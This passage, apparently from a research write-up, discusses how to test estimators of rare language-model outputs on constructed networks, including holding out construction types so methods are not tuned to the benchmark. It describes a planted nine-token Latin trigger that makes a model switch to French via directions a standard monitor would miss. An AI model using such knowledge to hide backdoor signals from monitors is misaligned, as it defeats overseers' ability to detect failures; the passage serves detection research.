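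Developers could also tune an estimator to the construction. A program that looks for a counting neuron and then runs the eight-state recursion would be exact on every run-of-seven network and useless on anything else. The best protection is to hold back whole types of construction, not just new examples of the same type. For example, developers might work with runs of a token and then be tested on rules about matching pairs, remainders or randomly generated automata. Because the probabilities are exact, organisers can select rules within a chosen range of rarity without the bias that comes from selecting on noisy estimates. Still, if every rule needs only a few states, a method could do well by extracting small automata, which may not carry over to language models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a collection of 121 RASP programs,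 which could add variety wherever organisers can calculate the probabilities.

A model may process planted triggers differently from failures it learns by accident, so tests on planted triggers may understate or overstate how well a method works on natural failures. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers planted a nine-token Latin phrase during training. The phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Its signal passes through the middle layers in directions separate from those the model normally uses to represent language. A method that monitors only the usual directions would miss it, and might do better on a failure that arose naturally. But if fine-tuning leaves a trigger detectable in the weights, a method that examines weights may do better on planted triggers than on natural failures.

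Researchers can test how much this matters by running the same estimators on built networks and on ordinary language models. For the language models, they can use outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which plain sampling can check. If the estimators rank similarly on both, the built networks are probably a relevant test, although the ranking could still change for rarer outputs. If the rankings differ, researchers can vary the graded signal, the number of interacting tokens and the tidiness of the weights one at a time to see which accounts for the difference.
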